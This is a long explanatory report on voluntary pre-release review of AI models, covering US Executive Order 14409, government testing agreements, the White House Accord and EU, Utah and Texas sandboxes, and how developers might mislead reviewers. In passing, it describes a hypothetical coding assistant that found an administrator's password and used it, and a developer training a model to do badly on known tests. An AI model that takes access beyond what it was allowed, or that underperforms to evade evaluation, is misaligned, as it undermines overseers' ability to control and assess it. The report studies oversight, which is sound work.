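# Voluntary pre-clearance of AI systems: how developers and regulators agree in advance, and what keeps the disclosures honest

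## What is voluntary pre-clearance, and why might a developer lie in it?

In voluntary pre-clearance, a developer asks a public authority to review an artificial intelligence (AI) system before release. The review ends in a finding, an assurance or an agreed set of conditions. In return for opening its system to inspection, the developer may get protection from certain lawsuits or fines, certainty about how the law will apply, or only goodwill in government. In some schemes, a private body that the authority recognises, such as an auditing firm, conducts the review. The practice is older than AI, as tax authorities have for decades agreed with companies in advance on how to tax particular transactions. Its use for AI is recent, and much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

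A current American example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set by classified tests. The developer can also give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This review is voluntary pre-clearance because developers may request or ignore it, although Section 3(c) of the order uses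 "preclearance" for something mandatory, listing it with licensing and permitting among requirements that the section does not authorise.

### Licensing, self-regulation and enforcement after harm

Under mandatory licensing, a developer has no choice about applying. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. Under American drug law, which works this way, a company that dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) questions cannot sell its drug, but a developer that dislikes the questions in a voluntary scheme can withdraw and release its model anyway. This limits how much an authority can demand, since no developer will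 accept a review more burdensome than the clearance is worth. It also makes the decision to apply informative. In the best case, developers of safe systems apply and developers of risky ones do not, which economists call a separating outcome.

Self-regulation leaves the public authority out of the review. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits, and the president described the approach as "self-policing". Outsiders take part, but the companies hire the auditors and assemble the oversight committee, which is due to meet by January 31, 2027, and will judge whether the companies have kept to the accord, as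 iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

When authorities act only after harm occurs, developers don't have to disclose anything in advance. American drug regulation worked almost this way before 1938. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover it. By the time they finished, as *Certified Safe* recounts, more than 100 people had died. Courts and prosecutors play a similar role for AI today. Section 4 of the June order, in the Federal Register text, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An authority that waits for harm doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it, but it acts too late to protect the first victims.

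### Four forms of pre-clearance

The loosest form is the testing agreement, which gives government evaluators access to a model without promising the developer any particular legal treatment in return. In the United States, the evaluators work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by November 2026 had become CAISSI. NIST, the center's parent institute, explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) that developers often provide a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed. The evaluators learn how the model behaves, while the developer gains some standing with officials and test results it can use to improve the product. Both sides must meet the access and confidentiality duties they have accepted, but the government can still act against the system later.

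In an advance agreement, the developer describes its system, what it does and its safeguards, and the authority binds itself to treat the system in a stated way as long as those facts and conditions hold. A medical regulator might agree that a hospital chatbot does not count as a medical device provided that it offers no diagnosis and a nurse reads every answer. The developer gains certainty but must keep to those conditions. The authority gets a narrower view of the system than it would from open-ended testing, because the application deals with one legal question and the developer drafts the account of the facts. If that account is false, the authority has made a commitment about a system that differs from the real one. The best-known model is the advance pricing agreement in tax, in which a company and a tax authority settle how to price dealings between the company's branches.

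In a safe harbour by certification, the legislature promises all developers that if they meet stated conditions, usually including a certificate from a recognised body, they will be protected from some liability or fines. The nearest American example is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires an audit to do business, but an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). California will also give official credentials to "independent verification organizations" that volunteer for them. Under a safe harbour of this kind, the certifier sees the evidence, while the state may see little more than the certificate. The statute binds courts and enforcement agencies within the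 scope of the protection, and the developer must keep meeting the conditions.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a developer tests its system for a limited time under relaxed or clarified rules. The developer follows a plan agreed with the authority, which refrains from enforcing the ordinary rules to the extent the plan allows. Officials can watch the system at work as well as read about it. The developer can lawfully try out an unfinished product, get early guidance on what the law requires, and gather evidence for later use. *Certified Safe* suggests that convincing proof of a frontier model's safety may require a controlled setting of this sort.

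### What the developer knows and the authority does not

All four forms depend on facts that the developer holds. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to government: how they collected and filtered the training data, what objectives they trained the model towards, what their own safety tests found, which accidents nearly happened, and when internal procedures failed. An evaluator with access only to the model can measure its behaviour in tests but cannot see past near-accidents. Verification also takes skill. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, judged that no US agency was well placed or well funded to audit AI systems. Government testing has grown since then, and by May 2026 NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations. That work has narrowed the gap in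 knowledge about how models behave, but it has done less to reveal what is in a company's files.

The gap matters because developers with something to hide often have the most interest in clearance. Suppose two companies offer systems that look alike from outside, and either would owe $500 million in damages after a serious accident. The safe system has a 1% chance of an accident and the risky one has a 20% chance, so the companies face expected damages of $5 million and $100 million. A safe harbour that halves damages would save the first company an expected $2.5 million and the second $50 million. Clearance is therefore worth twenty times as much to the company that an honest review would turn away. Insurers call this problem adverse selection, where the people keenest to buy cover tend to be those most likely to claim.

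The temptation to lie depends on what the developer gains from clearance. If the reward is reputation, a safe developer may want clearance at least as much as a risky one, because customers who cannot tell good systems from bad ones will otherwise treat it like its worst competitor. A testing agreement carries no legal promise, so a risky developer has less to gain by lying to get one than by lying to get a safe harbour. Regulators therefore have more reason to worry about who is applying when a scheme offers more legal protection.

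Developers of safe systems may lie too. *Certified Safe* gives three reasons why a firm might report fraudulent test data: the model really is unsafe, the firm wants overwhelming evidence to win approval quickly, or a few results are embarrassing. The second and third reasons can tempt a company whose product deserves to pass, so proof that an applicant lied does not prove that its system is dangerous.

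### Kinds of misrepresentation

The simplest misrepresentation is a false statement. For example, an invented company, Larkfield, seeks clearance for an assistant that writes and runs software. It reports that the assistant refused 99% of requests for malicious code, when its own log shows 84%.

The developer could instead give the correct figure but leave out an internal trial in which the assistant found an administrator's password and used it. Such an omission counts as misrepresentation if it is material, meaning that knowing about the trial could have changed the authority's decision.

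Larkfield could also run the safety test forty times, wording the requests differently each time, and submit only the best five runs. Every number would be real, and an official who repeated those five runs would probably get much the same results. The official could detect the selection only from the records of the other thirty-five runs.

A developer can also submit complete and honest evidence about one model, get it approved, and then release a different one. For example, Larkfield submits a version with extra safety training, finds it slow, and sells a faster one without that training. *Certified Safe* lists this kind of substitution among the hazards of enforcement, along with secretly using a model inside the company and releasing a model without the required safeguards.

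The last kind of misrepresentation begins with a true statement. Larkfield correctly says in its application that the assistant has no access to the internet, but four months later an update gives it a web browser. The misrepresentation starts when Larkfield knows that the statement is no longer true and keeps relying on the clearance without telling the authority. Developers routinely change their models after release, so a clearance with no duty to report changes can become outdated even if every statement in the file was true when written.

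A rule that punishes only false statements would catch the invented 99% and could miss much of the rest.

### Lying and not knowing

Massengill's own laboratory had cleared the 1937 medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company had not tested whether it was poisonous. A laboratory of the American Medical Association was the first to do that, after the deaths began. AI developers can be just as ignorant of their products' dangers, but with better reason. Kolt and colleagues point out that the risks of frontier models keep changing because their capabilities are often unpredictable. *Certified Safe* describes abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models grow, but acknowledges that researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Guha and colleagues add that some disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect.

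The statement "this assistant cannot write working malware" may therefore be false for different reasons. The developer may have seen the assistant do it, tested carefully and missed it, or kept the tests short to avoid finding out. The last case is awkward because no one could prove from the developer's records that it lied. Commercial pressure can also cut testing short, even when the developer isn't trying to avoid the answer. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through tests to meet a launch date.

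Penalties can deter a developer from lying, but they don't help one that doesn't know the truth, and they may do damage if the authority treats every false prediction as a lie. A scheme that produces many false alarms, by finding misrepresentation where developers told the truth, will lose careful applicants, who are free to stay away, and will reward companies for not looking for problems. Wording disclosures as reports of test results avoids some of these problems. "In two weeks of testing by these methods, we found no working malware" stays true even if a user later gets the assistant to produce some. If the authority doubts the claim, it can ask for the test records and check whether the developer reported what it found.

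Four things can keep such a disclosure honest. The first is the cost of applying. Every applicant bears a disclosure cost in staff time, testing, delay and exposed secrets, and making a risky system look safe adds a falsification cost. A developer gains nothing by lying if the two together exceed what a false clearance would bring in. The second is checking, whether by the authority's own tests, by auditors or through employees who report wrongdoing, which raises the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the misrepresentation. The third is penalties, from fines to revocation of the clearance, which leave a developer caught lying worse off than if it had applied honestly and been refused. The fourth is the value of future dealings. A developer that expects to bring its next model to the same officials would lose their trust, along with quicker or lighter reviews, if they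 caught it lying about this one.

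## What does government testing before release involve, and why do developers agree to it?

US government testing of AI models before release began with two voluntary agreements. NIST set up an AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction, and in August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Biden had also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems. President Trump ended that requirement within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). After that, evaluators depended on what developers agreed to show them.

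In June 2025 the new administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which he said included cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect these priorities, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

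According to NIST, the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Some testing can take place in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on national security risks from AI. NIST's announcement also includes information sharing, but it contains no requirement that developers hand over their own test records. If the invented company Larkfield signed such an agreement, evaluators might never hear about the internal trial in which its assistant used an administrator's password.

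### From hand-over to release

Executive Order 14409 added a second route in June 2026. Under the Federal Register text, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The classified tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition. CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

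If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it under terms that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and theft by insiders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. These precautions make disclosure less risky for the developer, since a stolen copy of an unreleased model could ruin the company.

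Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for CAISI, including training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block dangerous answers. If the model only refuses, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Testing without safeguards reveals those abilities, but evaluators also need the release version to find out how easily an attacker could defeat its protections. A developer that supplies only one version can mislead evaluators even if everything it tells them is true.

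The order's 30-day window closes when the model goes to trusted partners, organisations that the developer and the government choose together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If Larkfield planned to give its model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, officials could have it from September 1. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that an unsigned draft had a 90-day window. The shorter window delays developers less, but it gives evaluators less time to find anything a developer has hidden.

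The framework agencies later wrote may require more of developers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios' sources, says that company employees face limits on using a new model during a 30-day review. If that is right, developers who disclose their best model lose some use of it for a month, which would be a large burden for a company that relies on its own models to write software. According to the same article, the framework exempts open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

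OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. In A/B testing, a company tries different versions of a product on different groups and compares the results. The practice is ordinary and useful, but several versions of a model may exist during a review, so evaluators need a way to know which one the company will sell.

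The findings go first to officials and the developer. The order directs officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide what to share. Until June 2026, CAISI also published some of its assessments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told it to stop while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center was still not publishing in November. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News.

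When the review ends, the developer may release the model regardless of what the evaluators found, because the order gives officials no power to stop it. The developer gets no binding promise either, because under Section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Most executive orders contain such a clause. If officials found nothing wrong with Larkfield's model and another agency later restricted it, Larkfield could not use the order to hold the government to the first result. In that respect, the order is more like a testing agreement than an advance agreement.

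### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework on time. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said only participating companies would receive the details.

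Reports conflict on how much the largest developers knew beforehand. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the August 4 meeting. Campus Technology, following Politico, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. Both could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Either way, the companies at the meeting had an advantage over those that were not there. Semafor noted that a company that wasn't briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published.

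A lawsuit has produced some documents but not the full framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On October 13, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and who could read it. By early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release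 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy about the framework also makes it hard to know what developers are asked to disclose. An order about access to a model may not cover the company's internal records, but a framework could include detailed requests for them. The public cannot tell whether a developer would break the terms by not disclosing a failed safety test.

### Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute

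Like CAISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines American models but has no direct power to regulate them. AISI's findings are easier to see because developers report some of them in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for its GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. Neither card listed any from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some and reported them privately or asked the companies not to mention them, but outsiders cannot check.

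AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year and the British budget at about eight times that. AISI also works closely with other parts of the British government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer concludes that AISI has more influence at home than CAISI does, although neither can compel a developer to act.

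An American developer may find it easier to be open with a foreign institute like AISI, which plays no part in US export decisions. But what it tells AISI could still reach CAISI, because the two have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing. The American framework could also affect British access to models. Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them at all. If it does, AISI could lose the chance to test the most capable American models before release.

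### The White House Accord

The accord of September 2026 gives government evaluators no role. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They promised internal controls meant to detect dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry during training and use, and to keep the models from breaking into computer systems. The internal team and the outside auditor will send reports to the board committee. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

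Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord named no government auditor and no common testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, give them different amounts of access, and both announce that their controls work. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could narrow these differences over time.

The commitments had no deadlines until December 3, 2026, when officials met the companies and the White House announced some. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31. By the same day, they are to announce how they will implement controls that monitor alignment, meaning whether their models behave as the developers intend. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027.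 The companies only "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by that date. The deadlines do not specify what the auditor must be able to see. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

### Early warning and reputation

Government testing can improve a product. A developer that learns of a weakness from CAISI or AISI can fix it before a criminal finds it, and evaluators from security agencies may know attack methods that company staff have never seen. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it values this testing. After administration officials halted CAISI's public work, OpenAI spoke to them about preserving the center's power, and it later asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may also have preferred a technical agency to national-security officials, the likely alternative. The Hindustan Times reported that analysts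 were concerned developers might change their release plans if they feared that such officials would slow them down.

Taking part can also help a company's reputation. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but he did not say what officials had found. Neither side has to publish results, so a company can mention a review only when that helps it. The benefit to reputation would give developers a reason to be honest only if customers could learn how the review went.

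### Government contracts and binding rules

Government business gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with officials. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute showed other developers that a quarrel with one part of the government could endanger their government work, though it had nothing to do with testing before release. The link between testing and contracts remains a guess, because the administration has not publicly confirmed any conditions on funding or purchasing, according to Campus Technology.

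Developers may also take part to avoid stricter rules. The White House could not easily impose such rules alone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory licence would need either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. Without either, it argues, courts would quickly stop the attempt. A record of successful voluntary reviews would give companies an argument against a new statute.

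Yet some developers seem to want clearer rules rather than fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the government's reviews were inconsistent and hoped the framework would make them more consistent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Partly in response to these complaints, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

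### Pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI

The complaints about inconsistency followed two events in June 2026, after Trump signed the order but before agencies wrote the framework. First, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals. The Straits Times reports that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 publicly and Mythos 5 only to selected users. It temporarily disabled access to both and later made changes that met the administration's objections.

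Critics have described the decision more bluntly. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the administration "revoked public access" to Fable, and Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls the decision an order to shut Fable down. The restriction applied to foreign nationals, but a company that serves the public may have no quick way to establish every user's nationality, so it may have to close the service to everyone in order to comply.

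OpenAI faced pressure rather than a formal restriction. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making such a process a "long-term default" but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. Transformer describes the release as delayed and then approved.

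CAISI played only a small part in either decision, and its evaluations apparently had little influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that officials briefed CAISI's director on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the decision on Anthropic to a struggle among the president's advisers, several business leaders and others with access to him.

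These events make it hard to call the reviews fully voluntary. The order's text supports the explanation that The Next Web, a technology news site, gave when Trump signed it: companies could decline to take part without penalty. But an agency with export powers does not need the order to stop a release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation largely agreed in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the wider pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules a "shadow AI policy".

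"Licensing" is still too strong a word for what happened. A licence determines whether a developer may sell its product, but here a developer could refuse the review and release its model without trouble, or take part and still face restrictions. Nobody has shown that the administration would punish a refusal, but two interventions within a month gave any developer of a powerful model a reason not to refuse.

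A developer that expects trouble if it stays away will apply for testing whether its model is safe or dangerous. Pressure to take part therefore brings in more models, but it also means regulators can't tell safe models from dangerous ones by which developers apply.

It also raises the reward for lying. Under an ordinary testing agreement, a poor result should bring a developer little more than embarrassment and some repair work, but the developer has much more to lose if the result could lead officials to restrict a product. A company with a risky model would then gain about as much from misleading officials as it would under a licensing law, but the order has none of the penalties that such a law would normally include.

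### The case for a voluntary design

Agencies built the voluntary framework in 60 days without waiting for Congress, and they can revise it as models change. NIST says its agreements with developers also allow rapid adjustment. A statute would probably take longer to pass, and any technical thresholds in it might be out of date before it took effect.

Supporters also argue that companies know more than the government about testing AI. Semafor's *View* defends the White House on this ground, saying that most AI safety research happens in the private sector and that nobody expects an official to certify a model as "safe". On this account, the reviews are meant to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including in cyber operations. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and a few weeks' notice of a model that is good at finding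 such flaws would help it. A review with this aim only has to show officials what new models will be able to do, not decide whether they are acceptable, and a developer can help with that without losing anything.

Developers may be more candid when their answers are confidential. A developer that expects the press or its competitors to see its answers will have its lawyers write them. Under a promise of secrecy, its engineers can describe a weakness they have not yet fixed. This also limits what a mandatory scheme could achieve, since it is easier to legally require a company to submit a document than to make its staff volunteer what they suspect. The benefit of confidentiality depends on the company trusting officials to use the information only for the purpose it expected.

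### Secrecy, refusal and false information

*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published by Homeland Security Newswire, objects mainly to the secrecy. It argues that people accept evaluations because someone other than the company has checked the company's claims. If the public cannot learn the criteria or judge the evaluators, it has to take the White House's word as well as the company's. People may then suspect that a model's result depended on whether its maker had friends in government.

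According to the analysis, details useful to attackers should stay classified, but there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria for judging one. This answers much of the argument that secrecy is needed for candour, because developers can speak freely if their own submissions are secret, even when the rules are public. Tax authorities, for example, can publish the procedure for an advance pricing agreement while keeping each company's figures confidential. The stronger reason for keeping the criteria secret is that a developer who knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, but that would justify hiding only the test questions, not the definitions.

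A voluntary scheme also cannot make developers take part. The government would not know about a dangerous model if its maker chose not to disclose it. The reported exemption for open-source models would leave out systems that are hard to recall after release, because users can keep their own copies.

The order also sets no consequence for false information. It does not require developers to certify that a submission is complete or to correct it later, and it sets no penalty for submitting a different version from the one on sale. Other laws may punish a person who lies to federal officials, and the unpublished framework may have terms of its own.

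The order gives a leading role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under the administration. It may therefore struggle to run the tests it has been given, let alone investigate whether a company withheld anything.

### Who directs the testers

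The independence of CAISI, now called CAISSI, came into question in April 2026, when the White House removed its head, Collin Burns, four days after he took the job. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

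In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to The Information, which cited a White House official. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

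The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave a similar account in November. Two anonymous former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that political officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. No one in the article claimed that officials had already changed a test result.

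The defenders have a point about influence, since the center's tests apparently counted for little in the decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI when it sat at a distance from the White House. A developer may reasonably prefer that officials consult competent evaluators before they restrict a product. But with the center closer, the information would reach people with reasons other than safety to help or hurt a company faster, and a developer has to consider this before it discloses anything.

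Suppose Larkfield discovers that wording requests a certain way makes its assistant write working malware. If Larkfield tells the evaluators, their help in fixing the flaw is worth $2 million and the delay costs $1 million, so disclosure leaves the company $1 million better off. Now suppose the report also goes to political officials, and there is a 5% chance they will suspend the product, at a cost of $100 million. The expected loss from suspension is $5 million, so disclosure now leaves Larkfield $4 million worse off.

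Larkfield might still disclose the flaw if hiding it were riskier. But if the evaluators find the flaw themselves, Larkfield faces the same 5% chance of suspension and no added penalty for hiding it, so staying silent is the better choice unless discovery is certain. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever officials can use a disclosure against a company and treat companies that hide flaws no worse than companies that report them.

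Any authority with power over a release creates some of this fear, even an independent one. An independent evaluator can reduce it by committing to rules that developers can read in advance, such as letting companies repair the flaws they report before anyone considers restrictions. Such commitments are less believable when the evaluator is under political direction. Protect Democracy argues that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology. A company out of favour would have reason to disclose as little as possible, while a favoured company might disclose freely but have less reason to fix problems it expected officials to overlook.

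The center would mainly lose information that only the developer can supply. Evaluators can run the same tests on a model whoever directs them, but they rely on the developer to tell them about near-accidents, doubts among staff and flaws that nobody outside has noticed. Outside evaluators may fill part of the gap. Both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have promoted them, but the companies can limit their access or choose not to use them. There is no public evidence so far that a developer has withheld information from the center because of the center's ties to the White House. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a developer can be less candid while still submitting every model on time.

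## Which schemes offer legal protection in return for disclosure?

A developer that lets the US government test its model gets no legally enforceable promise in return. Other schemes do offer legal protection, usually in return for fuller disclosure. In some, officials withhold fines during a trial period. In others, a maker can update its product without a new review, or a court may count an audit in a developer's favour. California legislators considered going further in 2025 by giving developers of certified systems immunity from lawsuits, but the laws the state adopted in September 2026 give developers far less protection.

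### Relief from fines in European sandboxes

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires each member state to run a regulatory sandbox for AI or join one. Under Articles 57 and 58, a company may apply with a system it has not yet put on the market, and small companies normally pay nothing. The authority must answer within three months.

Once the company is accepted, it agrees a plan with the authority for what it will test, how and for how long. Suppose Larkfield enters with a tool that ranks job applicants. Its plan might let it run the tool on 2,000 old applications and require a weekly report on how often the tool wrongly rejected men and how often it wrongly rejected women. Officials would watch the trial, point out risks and explain what the Act requires.

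At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, results and lessons. Hiring tools are high-risk systems under the Act, so before they go on sale they must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. The exit report does not replace this assessment, but assessors and market regulators must count it in the company's favour and use it to speed up the assessment within reason.

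The main legal benefit, in Article 57(12), is that authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on it. It does not cover claims for damages, so if Larkfield tested the tool on real applicants and it wrongly rejected one, that person could still sue.

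The trial lasts as long as the project's complexity and scale justify, and the authority can extend it. The authority can also suspend the trial, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a serious risk that nobody can effectively reduce. A developer that hides a bad result would probably also lose its protection from fines, since it can hardly follow the authority's guidance in good faith while withholding information the guidance depends on. But losing the protection only leaves the developer in the same position as a company that never applied. Any further deterrent has to come from elsewhere in the Act, which sets separate fines for giving authorities false information.

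In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. For now, companies therefore risk fewer fines and have less need of a sandbox's protection. The package also narrows the high-risk category. The text that the European Parliament adopted on June 16, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), clarifies that AI in a product counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not qualify, so its maker has less reason to seek a sandbox. The package also extends some of the Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

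### Agreements with individual companies in Utah and Texas

Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act lets officials write a separate agreement for each company. The company joins a "learning laboratory" at the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and applies for what the law calls regulatory mitigation. It must show that it has the skill and money to test its product responsibly, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor those risks. The agreement can reduce fines or give the company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. Under the 2024 law, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, with one possible extension of 12 more. Every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

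Utah's first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Utah punishes people who practise therapy without a licence, and it was unclear when a chatbot's supportive replies would amount to therapy. ElizaChat raised this with the office, and in late 2024 the state agreed to give the company 30 days to correct a suspected violation before imposing penalties.

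The office was studying mental health chatbots more widely at the time, and in 2025 the legislature passed HB 452, which covers such chatbots in general. The law gives any company accused of unlicensed practice a defence if it has filed a policy with the state on matters such as testing and user safety, and has followed it. This came within months of one company negotiating a different, temporary form of protection.

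Participants in Utah's programme must immediately report harm to consumers, privacy breaches and unauthorised uses of data, and such an incident can lead to their removal. The rule gives officials early warning, but it also gives companies a reason to hide breaches, since reporting one may end their agreement.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, allows a company to test a system for longer, up to 36 months, and the state can extend the period for good cause. The application must describe the system and its intended use, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how the company will limit any damage. The company must also prove that it complies with any applicable federal AI law. During the trial, it sends the state quarterly reports on the system's performance, its efforts to reduce risk, and feedback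 from users.

In return, the attorney general cannot bring charges over a law that the state has waived for the trial, and state agencies cannot impose fines or suspend licences over it. The state cannot waive the act's own bans, such as the one on systems built to encourage suicide. Officials can remove a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public, or breaks federal law or a state law that has not been waived. The act does not list a misleading quarterly report as a separate ground for removal, so officials would have to show that the report broke another law or concealed an undue risk.

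### Medical software that changes after clearance

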